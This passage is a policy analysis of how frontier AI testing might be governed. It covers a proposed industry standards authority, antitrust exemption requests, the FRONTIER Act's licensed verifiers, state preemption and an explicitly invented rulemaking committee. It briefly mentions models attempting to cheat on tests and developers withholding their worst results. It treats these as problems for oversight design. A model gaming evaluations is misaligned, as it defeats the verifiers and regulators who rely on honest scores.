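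The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. Most US brokers that deal with the public have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, but the new authority would have no such supervisor. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers either. If membership is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a standard can leave.

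There are still good reasons to let developers write much of the technical material. A regulator who didn't know about the two settings that OpenAI changed for ARC Prize's puzzle games would have underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers also tend to be the first to notice when a test has become too easy for their models, and a private body could probably replace the test faster than an agency could amend a rule. A common standard could help a cautious developer that worries about losing customers to less careful rivals.

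Someone who knows how to make a test revealing also knows how to make it easy to pass. How much this matters depends on the subject. Developers and their critics probably want similar things from an incident report form or a rule on protecting model weights from theft. They are much less likely to agree on which test score should delay a release, and a developer's advice on that deserves the same caution as a manufacturer's estimate of its own compliance costs.

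Outside advisers might catch a weak test, but they can't withhold consent as NRDC could on the woodstove committee. The working group discussed possible scientific advisers including Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. It had not yet approached everyone on its lists. If Barnes became an adviser, the head of an organization that evaluates developers would also advise the body that decides who is qualified to audit them.

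李 also reports that the authority would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models at first, though it might later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that those developers would then have to meet standards they did not help write.

### The antitrust question

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, so when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, he asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request to Congress and federal regulators to let companies coordinate a slowdown.

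Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A month earlier, he had described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). That view would give him good reason to guard against rules that raise the cost again.

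*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that rules for such a consequential technology "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest of his own. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an exemption just to talk about safety. Several antitrust experts pointed out that the authorities had already said companies may share information about cybersecurity.

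Both sides have a point, because "safety conversations" could cover very different agreements. If developers agree on how to measure whether a model can write malicious code, each can still release its models when it likes. But an agreement not to release any model above a certain score restricts what customers can buy, even if it makes everyone safer. A shared test can also hurt small competitors. A test that costs $5 million per release would take 0.05% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion, but 5% for one that spends $100 million.

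A federal committee would reduce Ferguson's worry but not remove it. Its meetings would normally be public, the agency would issue the rule, and a company like Cohere could apply for a seat. However, the wood furniture committee was also federal, and its members still agreed on a list of chemicals at the expense of manufacturers who had no seat.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also known as H.R. 9925, would replace voluntary testing with legal duties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two House committees. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to make rules on three subjects:

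- the minimum content of the "frameworks" in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks;
- the licensing of independent verification organizations, which would check the largest developers;
- which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties.

All of these rules would go through notice and comment. A developer's own duties would depend on its size.

| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
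|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | The above, plus a public framework and a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | The above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

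A verifier would have more power than the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who get only the access the companies grant. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems whenever it reasonably needed them. It would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any important limit on its access. To get a licence, it would have to show its independence from the AI industry and explain how its methods would keep pace with the technology. It could lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

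That is a serious answer to the problem of firms checking themselves, but the developer would still choose and hire the verifier. Verifiers competing for OpenAI's business might be tempted to be lenient, and their licences would be at risk only after a failure came to light. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions one more safeguard, a yearly report to Congress by the Comptroller General on whether verifiers are independent.

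Verifiers would also find it hard to check whether a model meets the bill's standard, which is that its expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks. The developer knows the most about the benefits but has a reason to exaggerate them. A verifier who is an expert in cyberattacks may be no better than anyone else at estimating how many diseases a model will help cure.

The timing also leaves a gap. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that has room for a client. If no organization qualified, that duty would never begin, which is worryingly similar to what happened to OSHA's clause on slippery steel. The yearly audit would still take place, but it mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own framework.

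The Under Secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If Ferguson is right that competitive models are getting cheaper to build, some dangerous ones may eventually fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could then extend the rules to them.

Outside groups have already changed the bill. A draft that the sponsors circulated in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, backed the July version after the sponsors limited this preemption to the catastrophic risks that the bill covers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI developers, also praised the narrower preemption and the auditing provisions (Capitol Releases). The sponsors listened to critics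 and then decided for themselves what to change, much as the chairs of the European code did.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objects that the bill would still override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had protected employees and contractors from retaliation. Under the July text, an employee could confidentially report a serious incident, as any member of the public could, but the Under Secretary wouldn't have to review the report. Whistleblowing matters for evaluation because an employee may be the only person who can tell a verifier that a developer left out its worst test result.

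### State laws and the November elections

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the June draft borrowed heavily from similar laws in California, New York and Illinois. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main subjects as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires outside audits.

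If Congress does nothing, developers would have to comply with these state laws, and safety groups would still have them in place. The July bill could give developers a better outcome, because it would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on them. A mild federal rule could then spare them stricter state ones.

The elections made this less likely. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and took full control of six more state governments. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says that under her summary of 19 November, the federal rules would be a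 minimum and more protective state laws would survive.

Suppose complying with several different state laws would cost a developer 60, a strict federal rule 50, and a mild one 20. Suppose also that the states keep their own laws unless the federal rule is strict enough to satisfy them.

| Federal rule | Developer's cost if it replaces state laws | Developer's cost if it is only a floor |
|---|---|---|
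| None | 60 | 60 |
| Mild | 20 | 60 |
| Strict | 50 | 50 |

The developer prefers the mild federal rule if it would replace state laws. If states could still set stricter requirements, the developer does better with the strict federal rule, because the mild one would give states no reason to stop passing their own laws. Woodstove manufacturers were in much the same position in 1986.

The comparison works only if states would be satisfied, and AI laws are harder to rank than limits on smoke. A state might require more outside testing than the federal rule but allow more time for reporting incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would then decide which was "more protective".

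Developers may also expect the state laws to be struck down or overridden. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In July the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no power to do this. The White House also intervened in Utah's legislature, where a bill by the Republican lawmaker Doug Fiefia would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

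Safety groups can't count on Congress either. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The current bill also lapses when the new Congress begins in January, though Trahan can introduce another. Both sides may therefore expect to gain by waiting, developers because they think the courts will strike down the state laws, and safety groups because they think more states will pass similar ones. Fiefia, now a senator-elect, plans to reintroduce his proposal.

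Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that a single national approach would spare companies conflicting rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports his warning that inconsistent rules would hurt small businesses most. That seems plausible, but CCIA's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 deserves less weight. Most of that figure is extra tax revenue that CCIA, using its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI, so other parties to a negotiation could make little use of it.

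### A committee on testing before release

No agency has proposed a negotiated rulemaking committee on AI evaluation, so the committee below and its numbers are invented. It would decide what outsiders may test before a very large developer releases a model, and what the public learns about the results. It would not consider whether to slow AI development or override state laws, because its members disagree about those questions on principle and Congress is better placed to settle them.

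The FRONTIER Act wouldn't rule out a negotiated rulemaking committee, since negotiation comes before notice and comment, but its 180-day deadline would make one almost impossible. Applications for seats would take at least 30 days and public comment another 60, leaving the agency at most 90 days to choose members, negotiate and answer the comments. The woodstove committee's meetings alone took about five months. The Under Secretary could instead write the first rule without a committee, then ask one to negotiate its replacement through the yearly review that the bill requires.

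**Seats.** The committee has 15 members.

| Interest | Seats |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 1 |
| Very large frontier developers | 3 |
| Smaller developers, and developers that publish their models' weights | 2 |
| Safety, privacy and consumer groups | 3 |
| State officials who enforce AI laws | 2 |
| Businesses that build products on the models | 2 |
| Operators of computer networks that an AI agent might attack | 1 |
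| Organizations that test models | 1 |

Developers hold a third of the seats, the most that ACUS originally suggested for any one interest. The two groups of developers count as separate interests, so that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can't accept a costly test on behalf of their smaller rivals. This gives the smaller rivals a veto and makes agreement harder. The network operator is included because Hugging Face was harmed by a test it had no part in. Three independent specialists attend without a vote and state publicly whether the evidence supports each draft.

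CAISI's engineers would run proposed tests on existing models between meetings, as the national laboratories' analysts ran calculations for the Department of Energy's negotiating groups. The safety groups would also get money to hire two evaluators of their choice. Congress would have to pay for both.

Two analysts, acceptable to every interest on the committee, review the developers' confidential data. Each developer first lists every test of dangerous abilities it ran on its last two models, with dates and settings but no results. The analysts then visit the developers, check the lists against computing records, and choose which results to read. The lists keep a developer from showing only its best results. The analysts leave the raw data on the premises, where a second team could repeat the work. The committee gets only their conclusions and a note of anything a developer refused to show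 them.

Before the members draft anything, the developers' engineers, CAISI and an outside evaluator hold a joint trial, in which each team runs the same ten tests on the same two models. The members agree beforehand that the rule may include a pass mark if all three teams reach the same verdict on both models in at least nine of the tests. Otherwise, the rule will require only testing and disclosure. Running the trial first avoids OSHA's mistake with the slip testers.

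**First-stage duties.** Suppose the teams disagree too often for a pass mark. The members settle on four duties:

- the developer gives a licensed verifier the model, with and without its safeguards, at least 30 days before release;
- it also hands over the settings that produced its own best scores;
- the verifier reports each score twice, counting attempts to cheat once as failures and once as successes;
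- by the day of release, the verifier publishes what it tested, what it could not test, and whether it agrees with the developer's conclusions.

The 30-day period changes with the developer's record. If CAISI tests a model after release and finds a dangerous ability that the earlier tests missed, the period for the developer's next model rises to 60 days. After three releases without such a finding, it falls to 15 days. It never falls to zero, because CAISI may also have missed something.

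The Department reviews the rule 12 months after it takes effect. Any clause that names a particular test lapses then unless the Department confirms or replaces it. Until the Department does so, the verifier gets 60 days with each new model, so developers gain nothing by letting a test go out of date. Twelve months may be too long, given how fast scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose.

If the talks fail, the Under Secretary's first rule stays in force. It gives the verifier 90 days with each model but keeps the findings confidential, a combination meant to displease both sides. Suppose developers lose 10 points and the safety groups gain 6 from each 30 days of testing, while developers lose 5 and the groups gain 25 if the findings are published. Developers then lose 30 under the first rule and the groups gain 18. Under the negotiated rule, with 30 days of testing and publication, developers lose 15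 and the groups gain 31.

| Rule if the talks fail | Cost to developers | Worth to safety groups | Who prefers it to the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal rule | 0 | 0 | Developers |
| 90 days, findings published | 35 | 43 | Safety groups |
| 90 days, findings confidential | 30 | 18 | Neither |

The committee would most likely break down over this first rule, perhaps before it met. The administration that would have to write the rule cut back its voluntary review period in June and then asked three developers to agree on standards first. If the administration gave verifiers only ten days and kept their findings confidential, the first rule would cost developers about 3, and they would have no reason to accept a deal that cost them 15. Congress could put the 90 days into the statute, as it did with the limits on coke ovens, but the president could veto the bill. State officials could supply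 some of the pressure by preparing a stricter common rule and promising to accept the committee's rule in its place, much as Colorado accepted stoves that Oregon had approved.

The committee is next most likely to deadlock over developers that publish their models' weights. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so safety groups would want much longer than 30 days to test one. A small developer might not survive the wait, and it has a veto. The committee could offer these developers free testing by CAISI in exchange for a longer testing period, or leave them out of the first stage and accept the gap in coverage.

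A developer may also say, perhaps truthfully, that it kept no complete record of its tests. The analysts could then check its computing records for tests it hadn't listed. If it refused them access to those too, the safety groups would do better to leave at the second meeting than to spend the rest of their evaluators' time on results the developer had picked.
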